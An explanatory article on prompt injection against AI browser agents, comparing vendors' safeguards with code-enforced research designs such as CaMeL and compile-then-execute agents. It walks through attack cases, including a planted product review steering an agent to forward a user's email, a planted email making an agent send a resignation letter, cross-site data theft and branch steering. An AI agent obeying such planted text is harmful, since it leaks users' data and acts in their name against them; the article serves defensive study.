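# Logged-out modes, site restrictions, watch modes and action confirmations in AI browser agents

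## What browser agents do and which safeguards they ship with

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. People use them to compare products, fill in long forms, book tables and work through email. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity have all released one since the start of 2025. Strangers can put text on web pages that turns an agent against its user. Developers train their models to resist such text and run detectors to catch it. They also limit what a hijacked agent can do by running it without the user's logins, keeping it off certain sites, pausing it when the user looks away, or making it ask before it makes a payment or sends a message. Developers and security researchers disagree about whether these limits make browser agents safe enough to release.

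### From request to click

The user types a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in a repeated cycle. The model looks at the current page and picks one action, software in the browser carries it out, and the model looks at the result and picks again. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for the company's first browser agent, describes a model that works from screenshots and moves a cursor and keyboard much as a person would. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an agent that requests a page and reads the content it gets back. In Google's Chrome, the clicks happen on the user's own device while the model that chooses them runs in the cloud, 9to5Google (2026) reported. A task can take a few rounds or many, and in some of its tests OpenAI let Operator run for up to 400 steps.

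Suppose a user asks the agent to compare three printers and recommend one. The agent opens a shop's page, reads the specifications and scrolls down to the customer reviews. In one review, a stranger has written instructions for agents to open the user's email and send the recent messages to an address the stranger controls. If the model mistakes these instructions for part of its task, it will next open the mail site, and the browser will carry out that action just as it carried out the scrolling. The user didn't request this and may be busy in another window.

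This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. The full name is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text for the agent to find instead of addressing it directly. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written for the Chrome security team, lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear, so the attacker doesn't need to own a website. The printer review is invented, but it resembles the developers' own warnings. Anthropic's example is a message that gets the agent to forward the user's other emails while it drafts replies. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that reads a malicious comment while looking for a restaurant and then fetches a password reset code from the user's Gmail.

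A browser agent may follow commands written in a product review because its language model doesn't keep commands separate from data. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page all reach the model as input, and it works out from the whole what to do next. A well-written conventional program does keep them separate, so a shop can store a review full of commands without running any of them. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Perplexity's Comet browser passed page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions.

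Marking the boundary between trusted instructions and page content helps somewhat. Google does this with a technique it calls spotlighting, which directs the model to strongly prefer instructions from the user and the system over anything on the page. But the model has to apply that preference correctly on every page, even when attackers are trying to make it fail. Developers also can't tell the agent to ignore every instruction it reads, because it has to follow some, such as "choose a size" or "enter a delivery address", to get through a checkout. Parker accordingly describes Chrome's planning model, which decides the next action, as "inherently vulnerable" to injection.

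### Session cookies and signed-in browsers

How much a hijacked agent can do depends largely on where its browser is signed in. When a user logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small file that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats whoever presents that file as the user, without asking again for a password or a code from the user's phone, until the cookie expires or the user signs out. Anthropic tells administrators that when people import cookies from another browser, sites "open already signed in". In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI similarly warns people leaving its Atlas browser not to share cookie or session files unless they trust the recipient and understand what access the files may give.

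A hijacked agent doesn't have to steal the cookie first, as an ordinary thief would, because it already runs in the browser that holds the cookie. In the printer example, the agent never needs the mail password because going to the mail site brings up the inbox. The same is true of the bank, the employer's documents and every other site where the user is signed in. Google says in its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that its agent can reach "the same sites that you do, including sites you're signed into".

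Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading another site's data. A script in a shop's page, for example, cannot read an inbox open in another tab. An AI agent can read both, because it moves between sites as its user does. Researchers tested several agents in January and February 2026 for the University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They concluded that in several of these browsers the policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They carried out a cross-site data theft in Atlas and found that the preconditions for the same attack, given a successful injection, also existed in Chrome with Gemini, Claude's extension and Comet.

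### The products and whose logins they use

Some agents work inside the user's everyday browser, with its cookies. Others get a browser of their own, which starts out signed in nowhere.

| Product | Released | Status in December 2026 | Where the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January 2025 | Merged into ChatGPT agent in July 2025; its site is closed | Its own remote browser |
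| Comet (Perplexity) | 9 July 2025, limited; 2 October 2025, free to all | Available; browser control requires credits | The user's browser |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | Withdrawn | Its own remote browser |
| Claude for Chrome, now Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | August 2025, pilot; 26 August 2026, general release | Available on paid plans | The user's Chrome, with existing logins |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 21 October 2025 | Closed on 9 August 2026 | The user's browser, with a logged-out option |
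| Auto browse in Gemini in Chrome (Google) | 28 January 2026 | Available to subscribers | The user's Chrome, with existing logins |
| Built-in browser of the ChatGPT desktop app (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Available | A browser inside the app, with its own cookies |
| Cloud browser of ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Available on most paid plans | A remote browser, with its own cookies |

OpenAI has changed its product lineup the most. It released Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States and merged it into ChatGPT agent six months later, according to a later note in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). It also launched Atlas, a complete browser with an agent mode, on macOS and closed it within ten months. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the closure as a reshuffle, since Atlas's functions moved into a desktop app and a cloud service. The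 app's built-in browser keeps its own cookies. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to a Chrome extension when a task needs their existing logins. With OpenAI's current products, the user's choice of browser therefore partly determines which logins the agent can use.

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's mode for longer tasks, uses a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer and takes no cookies from the user's own machine. The browser did not accept credentials either until 25 August 2026, when it gained a sign-in form, Notebookcheck reported. OpenAI says the model never sees the username or password entered there. But the session persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. If a user has signed in to their mail there, an agent hijacked a week later may still have access to the inbox.

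Google's agent was first available only on the two more expensive subscription tiers in the United States. On 3 December 2026, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus tier there and in India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Perplexity opened Comet to everyone in October 2025 (PPC Land, *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost*), but by September 2026 it had put browser control behind what it calls Computer credits, which annoyed paying subscribers (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). The most recent dispute over Comet, a class action reported on 30 November, concerns whether a browsing-history setting works, not hijacking (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*).

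### Preventing a hijack and limiting its damage

A developer can try to keep the planted review from misleading the model, or can limit the harm when it does.

Developers use training and detectors to keep agents from following malicious instructions on web pages. Anthropic collects each attack that succeeds against a current model and uses the collection to train later models and its detectors. Detectors are separate programs, usually AI models themselves, that scan what the agent reads. Operator's monitor paused the task when it suspected an injection on the screen. Chrome runs a classifier on every page its agent sees, and Anthropic's equivalent warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion. These measures have reduced the success rate of attacks in the developers' own tests, to zero or close to it in Anthropic's latest figures. But they depend on recognising attacks, including ones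 nobody has written yet. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it conceded in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that its safeguards "will not stop every attack".

The second job is to shrink what a deceived agent can do, and four safeguards recur across the products.

In logged-out mode, the agent runs without the user's existing cookies and isn't signed in to any site unless the user allows it. Atlas offered this mode as an option. In the printer example, the agent would follow the review to the mail site and find a login page.

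A site restriction blocks the agent from a site or a category of sites, or makes it ask before entering. Chrome asks before its agent opens certain banking and medical sites, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before opening any new site, and companies can limit Claude in Chrome to domains they approve. If the mail site is blocked, the agent can't carry out the planted instruction there, but it also can't help with the user's email.

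Watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites unless the user keeps its tab in view. Operator applied it to some sites, including email services, and Atlas did something similar for financial institutions. A hijacked agent can still open the user's inbox, but it can only work there while the user has the tab in view.

An action confirmation requires the user to approve a particular step, such as making a payment or sending a message, before the agent takes it. If a user asks about printers and the agent then requests approval to email a stranger, the request should look odd.

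OpenAI's Operator report calls confirmations and watch mode "speed bumps for potential attackers", though OpenAI presents both chiefly as protection against the model's own mistakes. In its trials, Operator emailed the wrong recipient and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Safeguards that catch random mistakes like these may work less well against an attacker who knows about the safeguards and plans around them.

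How well the safeguards work, and who is harmed, also depends on what the planted review asks for. If it tells the agent to buy something from the same shop, where the user is signed in with a stored card, a site restriction helps little because the task requires the shop. The user is also less likely to notice a problem when asked to confirm, since a purchase looks much less out of place during a shopping task than an email to a stranger does. If the review instead tells the agent to message all the user's contacts, the user may lose nothing directly, but dozens of people who never chose to use an agent receive a message written by a stranger and sent in the name of someone they trust, and nobody can recall it.

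Two safeguards with the same name can be enforced differently. A hard limit is enforced by ordinary program code, which text on a page cannot override. Chrome's check against its list of sensitive sites works this way, though the user can still approve the visit. A model-judged safeguard works only if an AI model correctly recognises the situation. Parker describes Chrome's pause before purchases and messages more cautiously than its site check, saying the agent "will try to pause". A planted review that can mislead a model about its task might also mislead it about whether a step needs approval.

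With its general release, Claude in Chrome began to rely even less on user approval. By default, a second model now checks each proposed action against the user's original request, then approves or blocks it. Users who would rather approve actions themselves can turn off this automatic review in the settings.

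## The case for releasing browser agents with layered safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all admit that prompt injection can still get past their defences, and all three have released browser agents anyway. They defend the choice by comparing injection to scams. Phishing emails have fooled people for decades and nobody expects them to stop, but people still use email because filters catch most of them and other checks limit the damage from a single mistake. By the same reasoning, a company can release a browser agent that can still be fooled, as long as attacks rarely succeed, take real effort to develop and do limited damage when they get through.

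Two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that constant testing and quick repairs can keep lowering the risk. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to lie successfully, so software caps the refunds. OpenAI argued that filters for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks because they have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. It therefore also checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, the product either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer.

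The Decoder called the comparison misleading in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. David Kohlbrenner, one of the University of Washington researchers who tested the browsers' same-origin protections, said agents are "still open to attacks that human users wouldn't fall for". People also differ in what fools them, whereas everyone using the same agent relies on the same model, so text that fools one user's agent may well fool thousands, though a single fix can protect them all. The comparison does show that a company can reasonably release a product with an unsolved security problem, but the claim that agents are about as hard to fool as people needs separate evidence.

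### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's December post describes how the company tries to find attacks before criminals do. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes it more likely to repeat those that score well. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which simulates how the browser agent would respond. The attacking model then receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the draft and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over outside attackers because the company doesn't show outsiders the agent's reasoning.

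Reinforcement learning suits this job because a serious attack, such as an unauthorized bank transfer, takes many steps, and the attacker learns only near the end whether it worked. OpenAI reported that its attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported.

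In OpenAI's published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on that, the agent opens the planted email, treats its instructions as authoritative and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI's description of the example doesn't mention a confirmation step, although OpenAI tells users in the same post that agents are designed to ask before sending an email.

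OpenAI updated Atlas in response to this new kind of attack. It trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and gave the new model to every Atlas user. It plans to repeat this process, concentrating on attacks that still succeed against the current agent and adding techniques it sees real attackers use. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped or how much of the improvement carries over to attacks that OpenAI's attacker hasn't found.

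OpenAI also advised users to use logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need their accounts, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to give the agent narrow instructions. A broad request, such as to review all one's email and take "whatever action is needed", makes it easier for a planted instruction to pass as part of the task.

### Anthropic's staged release

Anthropic released its agent in stages. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, called browser-using AI "inevitable" and announced a pilot of the extension with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. Anthropic asked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and blocked the agent from financial sites. It argued that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice, so it needed to observe real use before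 it could build good defences. It also said it had vulnerabilities to fix before general release and wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero".

Anthropic based the next two stages of the release on falling attack success rates. In November 2025 it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, reporting that attacks on its newest model succeeded 1.4% of the time in an internal test, and warned that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". By August 2026 the rates in its tests were at or near zero with all safeguards running, and Anthropic said its defences gave it "the confidence" to release the extension on every paid plan.

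The argument for starting with a pilot is more careful than "injection is like phishing", since a pilot limits how many people bear the risk while the company is still learning. But Anthropic's pilot announcement never said how close to zero was close enough, so the company could judge for itself when it had met the condition. Criminals also have little reason to write attacks for a thousand testers, so a pilot without incidents is weak evidence of what will happen once millions of people have the agent. A pilot is more useful for learning what people ask the agent to do and where the safeguards get in their way. Parker made a similar point about Chrome, writing that Google could hardly balance security against friction without seeing how users' tasks run into its limits.

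OpenAI moved faster with Atlas, offering agent mode as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers on launch day. By then it had nine months of experience with Operator and ChatGPT agent, but both ran only in remote browsers, without the user's existing logins.

### Google's mix of code and models

Google puts more emphasis on defences that don't depend on a model's judgement. Parker says the aim is to make it "difficult and costly for attackers to cause harm". Chrome combines hard limits with models that handle what code can't easily judge, including one that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's request.

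Google also tests its agent by attacking it. Security researchers write a starting set of attacks, language models produce variations, and an automated system builds malicious test sites from them. Google prioritizes routes that could reach many people, such as social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as those that make payments or leak credentials. Its engineers check how often these attacks succeed whenever they change the product, so they notice if a change makes the agent easier to hijack. Chrome's automatic updates deliver fixes to users. Google also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries, which brings in people who don't share its engineers' assumptions.

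### What the argument depends on

All three versions depend on the same four assumptions: an attack that gets past one layer will usually fail against another, vendors will fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, users will do what the safeguards require of them, and the agent's benefits will outweigh the remaining harm. Evidence published since the first releases is relevant to each assumption.

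Layered safeguards work best when the layers fail independently. Suppose an agent has three layers and each stops nine attacks in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. If whatever gets past the first layer also gets past the others, one in ten gets through, and the extra layers add nothing. The University of Washington finding about the same-origin policy is close to the second case, because one successful injection can also defeat the separation between sites. Anthropic's results are mixed. On its newer, harder test, the detectors it had in November 2025 cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. With improved detectors and a second model checking each action, the rate for the later Opus 5 fell from 3.8% to zero. An extra layer can evidently add a lot of protection or very little, and users can't tell which from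 a vendor's list of layers.

Central monitoring gives vendors an advantage over attackers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) granted this in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, a sceptical commentary on a statement by OpenAI's security chief. He wrote that a company running a central service can watch for new attack patterns across all its users and shorten the time each one works. He added that this does not help the people an attack hits first.

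So far, few capable attackers seem to be trying. When Google searched an archive of billions of public web pages for known injection techniques, it mostly found site owners who appeared to be running experiments or pranks, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. However, malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan also excluded social media, which Google left for a later study, and private inboxes, which aren't in a public archive. The results are encouraging about present harm, but they also mean that serious criminals have barely tested how fast vendors can respond.

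Researchers who reported flaws to vendors have had discouraging results. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tried to leak data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) reported the findings. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) withheld product names because the affected vendors had declined coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement in which researchers and a company agree when to publish a flaw. The University of Washington researchers gave vendors more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave replied thoughtfully, OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by mid-April. A vendor that waits for a complete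 attack loses some of the head start that OpenAI's automated attacker is supposed to provide.

Developers also expect users to help protect themselves. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists logged-out mode, watch mode and confirmations as defences alongside model training and monitoring. Google tells users that monitoring their tasks is "the most important way to protect against risk" and that its safeguards aren't meant to replace it. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts and avoiding sites with user-generated content from unknown sources. Taken literally, this last piece of advice rules out most shops with customer reviews, including the one in the printer example.

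Anthropic has since produced strong evidence that people are poor at reviewing an agent's approval requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers using Anthropic's programming agent, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine approval request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the outcome, and a programming tool asks for approval far more often than a browser agent has to. Still, browser users would have to do much better than these testers for human approval to be a dependable layer, and Anthropic responded to the results by handing most approvals to a model.

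The vendors' terms still hold the user responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic tells users, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including purchases, published content and messages. Google makes users responsible for Gemini's mistakes and for "unexpected results like purchases". OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for what its agentic features do for them, for supervising those features and for taking up payment errors with the bank. Such terms make sense when the user chose or at least approved the action, but they are harder to defend when a stranger's text caused it and the product's default settings never brought it to the user's attention. They also mean that the company deciding how much risk is acceptable expects someone else to bear much of the loss.

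Vendors argue mostly by example that the benefits of browser agents outweigh the harm. Google's *The new era of browsing* describes an agent that identifies the items in a picture, finds similar ones and fills a cart within a budget. Anthropic reported in its pilot announcement that its staff had seen "appreciable improvements" in managing calendars, drafting email and handling expense reports, but it gave no measurements. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said it was "reasonable to be skeptical that the tradeoff makes sense for everyday users".

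The strength of the vendors' case for release surely depends on the task. The case is strong for an agent that compares printers without logging in to anything, because it saves the user some time and puts little at risk. It's weaker for the work vendors advertise most, which happens inside people's accounts. Anthropic's staff used the agent to draft email, but the company's safety guidance strongly advises against using it on sites that contain other people's personal information, as almost any inbox does.

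## The case that only limits enforced in code count

Critics of layered safeguards object to letting an AI model make safety decisions when strangers write some of what it reads, because text that hijacks an agent may also get past safeguards that rely on a model's judgment. They argue that developers should rely on limits enforced in code and give agents less access to begin with.

Bargury (2026), in the conference talk summary *PleaseFix*, complains that AI browsers throw away decades of security engineering and rely mainly on safety training instead. Michael Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the matter. He calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". A patch that leaves the rest of the product unchanged can fix a bug but not a weakness that comes from the design. After his team hijacked agents from five vendors,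 he said, "This is not a bug we can patch away", according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the other 1% and can reuse whatever they find. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) concludes that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking. That standard is stricter than the one people apply to email itself, so it makes sense only if a hijacked agent does more damage than a deceived person, or if attackers can repeat the attack with less effort.

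### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, each program gets only the access its task requires. An agent comparing printers needs access to a few shops and perhaps a review site. If it cannot reach the user's mailbox, the emails won't leak even if the planted review deceives it completely. This protection doesn't require anyone to predict how the attacker will word the instructions.

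Access can also be limited to certain actions within a site. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that checks the browser's requests to websites and blocks any that the current task doesn't permit. It could let an agent comment on issues at a software site but do nothing else there, or check out at a shop only below a set price. The website's developers describe what each request does, and a language model picks the rules that fit the user's task. The design therefore still relies on a model, but that model works from the user's request, before the agent meets any hostile page. The model picked the right rules more than 94% of the time.

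Least privilege helps less when the task needs the sensitive account. An agent that drafts email replies has to read the inbox. A developer could withhold permission to send, but a hijacked agent can still leak text, for example by opening a web address that contains the text.

### Separating the planner from the reader

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a way to give an assistant access to private data without letting outsiders direct it. The design splits the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools such as the mailbox, but it never receives text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller an instruction to fetch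 it, and the controller stores the text under a label. The privileged model then sends an instruction to summarize whatever is under that label. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller shows it to the user. The privileged model has handled only labels, so a command in the email never reaches it. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

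The pattern also has a gap, because an attacker can still change the data the plan uses. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The privileged model then carries out its plan as written and sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that an injection can't add an action to such a plan but can still leak data through the actions already in it.

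Researchers at Google DeepMind had pointed out this gap, and in 2025 they designed CaMeL to close it. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. If a quarantined model extracts Bob's address from an email, the address inherits the email's tag. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, a policy might let email go only to trusted addresses, and the interpreter can ask the user before sending to any other. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can still change a value. But it can't give the planner instructions, and the policy limits what the program may do with the changed value.

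On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools such as email and calendars, CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, the prompting technique Chrome uses, at a "comparatively modest utility cost" (*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026)). But someone has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's designers also acknowledge that users may tire of approval requests. The decision would then rest with a person who no longer reads them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies the broader idea, limiting what an agent can do, to ten kinds of application.

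### Moving these designs to the web

Limits are harder to enforce in code when the agent uses a browser. A tool called "send email" always sends email, but a click might open a product page, place an order or delete an account, depending on what is under the cursor. The agent usually has to look at the page to find out, and the page mixes the shop's own buttons with reviews written by strangers.

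One response is to have the agent plan the whole task before it opens the page. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, call the usual cycle of looking at a page and then acting "insecure by design". They examined WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on shopping, forum and software sites, and judged that an agent could plan every task in advance if each site offered a complete, documented set of operations. For 81% of the tasks, no model would have to read site content.

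Members of the same Berkeley group then built such an agent, Baya, which they describe in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Baya completed more tasks than an ordinary browsing agent, partly because the researchers had prepared each site's operations by hand. An ordinary agent given the same operations completed 66.7% of tasks, still fewer than Baya. None of the 84 test attacks moved Baya towards the attacker's goal. The ordinary agents took at least a first step towards it in 16% to 26% of cases but almost never reached it, so the test is better evidence about Baya's design than about how much harm it would prevent.

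In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried advance planning without prepared operations. Their planner has to anticipate whatever might appear on the screen, so its average plan runs to 213 lines of code with about 40 branches. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which branch applies. They found that an attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so that the program follows a branch the planner wrote for a different purpose. They call this branch steering, and the two kinds of cross-check they tried didn't reliably stop it.

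Another response is to show the agent the page but hide the parts that strangers wrote. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews, comments and advertisements with placeholders. The agent can query a quarantined model about the hidden content, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. In the printer example, the agent could learn how many reviewers complain about paper jams without reading their reviews. It could report what a reviewer suggests only if the user approved the text first, because that requires free text.

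*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) hides private information as well and lets the agent reveal hidden text when it needs to. Once the agent has read a stranger's text, code requires the user's approval before any step that could use the user's accounts. Both designs work best when website operators label which parts of their pages are trustworthy. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) works without the operators' help. A model labels the page instead, and code stops that model from seeing most of the content that could mislead it.

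| Design | Tasks completed | Successful test attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | 77.8%, against 55.1% for ordinary browsing | None | Operations prepared for each site; 327 seconds per task instead of 60 |
| Foerster and colleagues | Up to 57% of a leading agent's performance with five tries, 28% with one | Branch steering worked | Many lost tasks |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Largely unchanged, except where free text is needed | None | Page labels; up to 1.84 times the price |
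| Zverev and colleagues | 67% to 86%, depending on the model | None | Labels from site operators; 1.84 approvals per completed task |
| Villa and Tan | 26.6%, down from 29.9% | 0.7%, down from 85.5% | A model sets the labels and can make mistakes |

The tests differ too much to rank the designs. Losses are small where someone has prepared or labelled the websites, and large for Foerster and colleagues, who worked without such preparation or labels. Villa and Tan also worked without them and lost little, but their agent failed at 70% of its tasks even when undefended. Zverev and colleagues also assumed that the user can always tell a dangerous approval request from a harmless one. In Anthropic's study of its programming agent, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that real users would do much worse.

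### Which shipped safeguards are hard limits

The browser agents on sale mix code and judgement, and a product's list of safety features doesn't always reveal which is which.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode in Atlas | Whether the agent has the user's cookies | Hard limit |
| Company list of approved sites in Claude in Chrome | Whether the site is on the list | Hard limit |
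| Question before each new site in ChatGPT's cloud browser | Whether the site is new, then the user's answer | Hard limit that the user can lift |
| Chrome's question before sensitive sites | A list of sites, then the user's answer | Hard limit that the user can lift |
| Chrome's check on web addresses the model writes | Whether the address is already known and public | Hard limit |
| Chrome's limits on which sites a task may involve | A model picks the relevant sites and code helps keep the agent to them | Mixture |
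| Chrome's second model, which vets each action | A model's judgement, with page content kept from it | Mixture |
| Chrome's pause before purchases and messages | Whether a model recognises the step | Model-judged |
| Automatic review in Claude in Chrome | A second model's judgement | Model-judged |
| Detectors for planted instructions | Whether a model recognises the attack | Model-judged |

Watch mode doesn't fit neatly into the table because code can check whether the tab is in view, but the user still has to notice if something is wrong.

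Chrome's vetting model shows how a mixture can help. Parker says Google based it partly on the dual-model pattern and on CaMeL. The vetting model sees a description of the proposed action but none of the unfiltered page, so a planted review can't reach it directly. But the planning model has read the review, and a hijacked planner might propose a harmful action that looks like part of the task. The vetting model would probably reject an email to a stranger during a printer search, but it would have a harder time catching an order for the wrong printer.

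A confirmation can be a hard limit or a safeguard that relies on a model's judgement, depending on what triggers it. In Chrome, code triggers the question before the agent visits a sensitive site, but the agent asks about a purchase only if a model recognises it as one. Chrome also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to saved passwords. The user sees all of these as questions in a browser window. But if a planted review convinces the model that the "place order" button only shows delivery costs, the purchase question may never appear, and the user won't know that a safeguard has failed.

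### What hard limits miss and what they block

Defenders of layered safeguards reply that hard limits are blunt, and OpenAI's strictest setting is an example. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional mode for people at high risk, such as executives. It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no request can carry private data to an attacker's site. It also switches off some features for which OpenAI can't give "strong deterministic guarantees", including agent mode, so it protects people from a hijacked browser agent by removing the agent. Even then, OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that data might still leak through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features.

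The research designs rule out some legitimate work too. Baya can't handle a request to read the boss's email and do whatever it says, because the program must be written before the email is opened, and the steps are in the email. Chow and colleagues concede that the ordinary approach is still better for open-ended exploration, sites that change often and tasks that span many websites. Those cases cover much of what people want from a browser agent, including comparing printers across shops that nobody has prepared in advance. Fixed plans also don't stop a planted review from making the agent recommend a bad printer, since reading reviews and choosing a product are both part of the task.

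An attacker can sometimes get around a hard limit as well. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from navigating directly to a particular site, it ran a web search and clicked on the result. Their extension therefore checks network requests, because every click and search in the browser eventually produces one. It wouldn't necessarily catch a step that another service takes from its own computers. In one of Zenity's demonstrations, Atlas used another AI assistant to complete an Amazon purchase, CTech reported.

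Bargury credits some vendors with boundaries in code and human review that "meaningfully made our lives as hackers difficult", but says his team found ways past those too. His evidence supports putting hard limits first, but how well a limit protects depends on how many routes to the same harm it covers. Withholding the mailbox login covers more routes than blocking the mail site's address, because the agent meets a login page however it reaches the mailbox. But someone who needs the agent to answer email has to give it access, and so loses that protection.

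## The case against using browser agents with real accounts

Some critics conclude that people shouldn't give a browser agent access to their accounts at all, because no set of safeguards available today justifies letting an agent read strangers' text in a browser signed in to their email, bank or work accounts. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has argued this most persistently. Industry analysts and national cyber agencies have given organisations similar advice, though most of it doesn't go as far as recommending a ban.

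### Willison's argument

After Brave found flaws in Comet, Willison wrote in August 2025 that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". The next day Anthropic announced its Chrome pilot and reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of its test attacks to 11.2%. Willison called this "still a catastrophic failure rate". He thought Anthropic's approach was the most open-eyed he had seen, but he still expected it to fail.

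Preventing nine in ten deaths would be excellent for a seat belt, but the same success rate is weaker protection against attackers, who study defences and can try again. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attackers can also target many people at once. At the same 1% rate, a planted comment read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 100 of them.

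Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again. But an attacker can subscribe to the same product, test attacks in private, discard those that fail and publish the rest when it suits them. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged at the launch of Atlas that adversaries would devote "significant time and resources" to such work. Willison said his distrust of guardrails stems from this, and worried that talk of "defense in depth" would give users a false sense of security.

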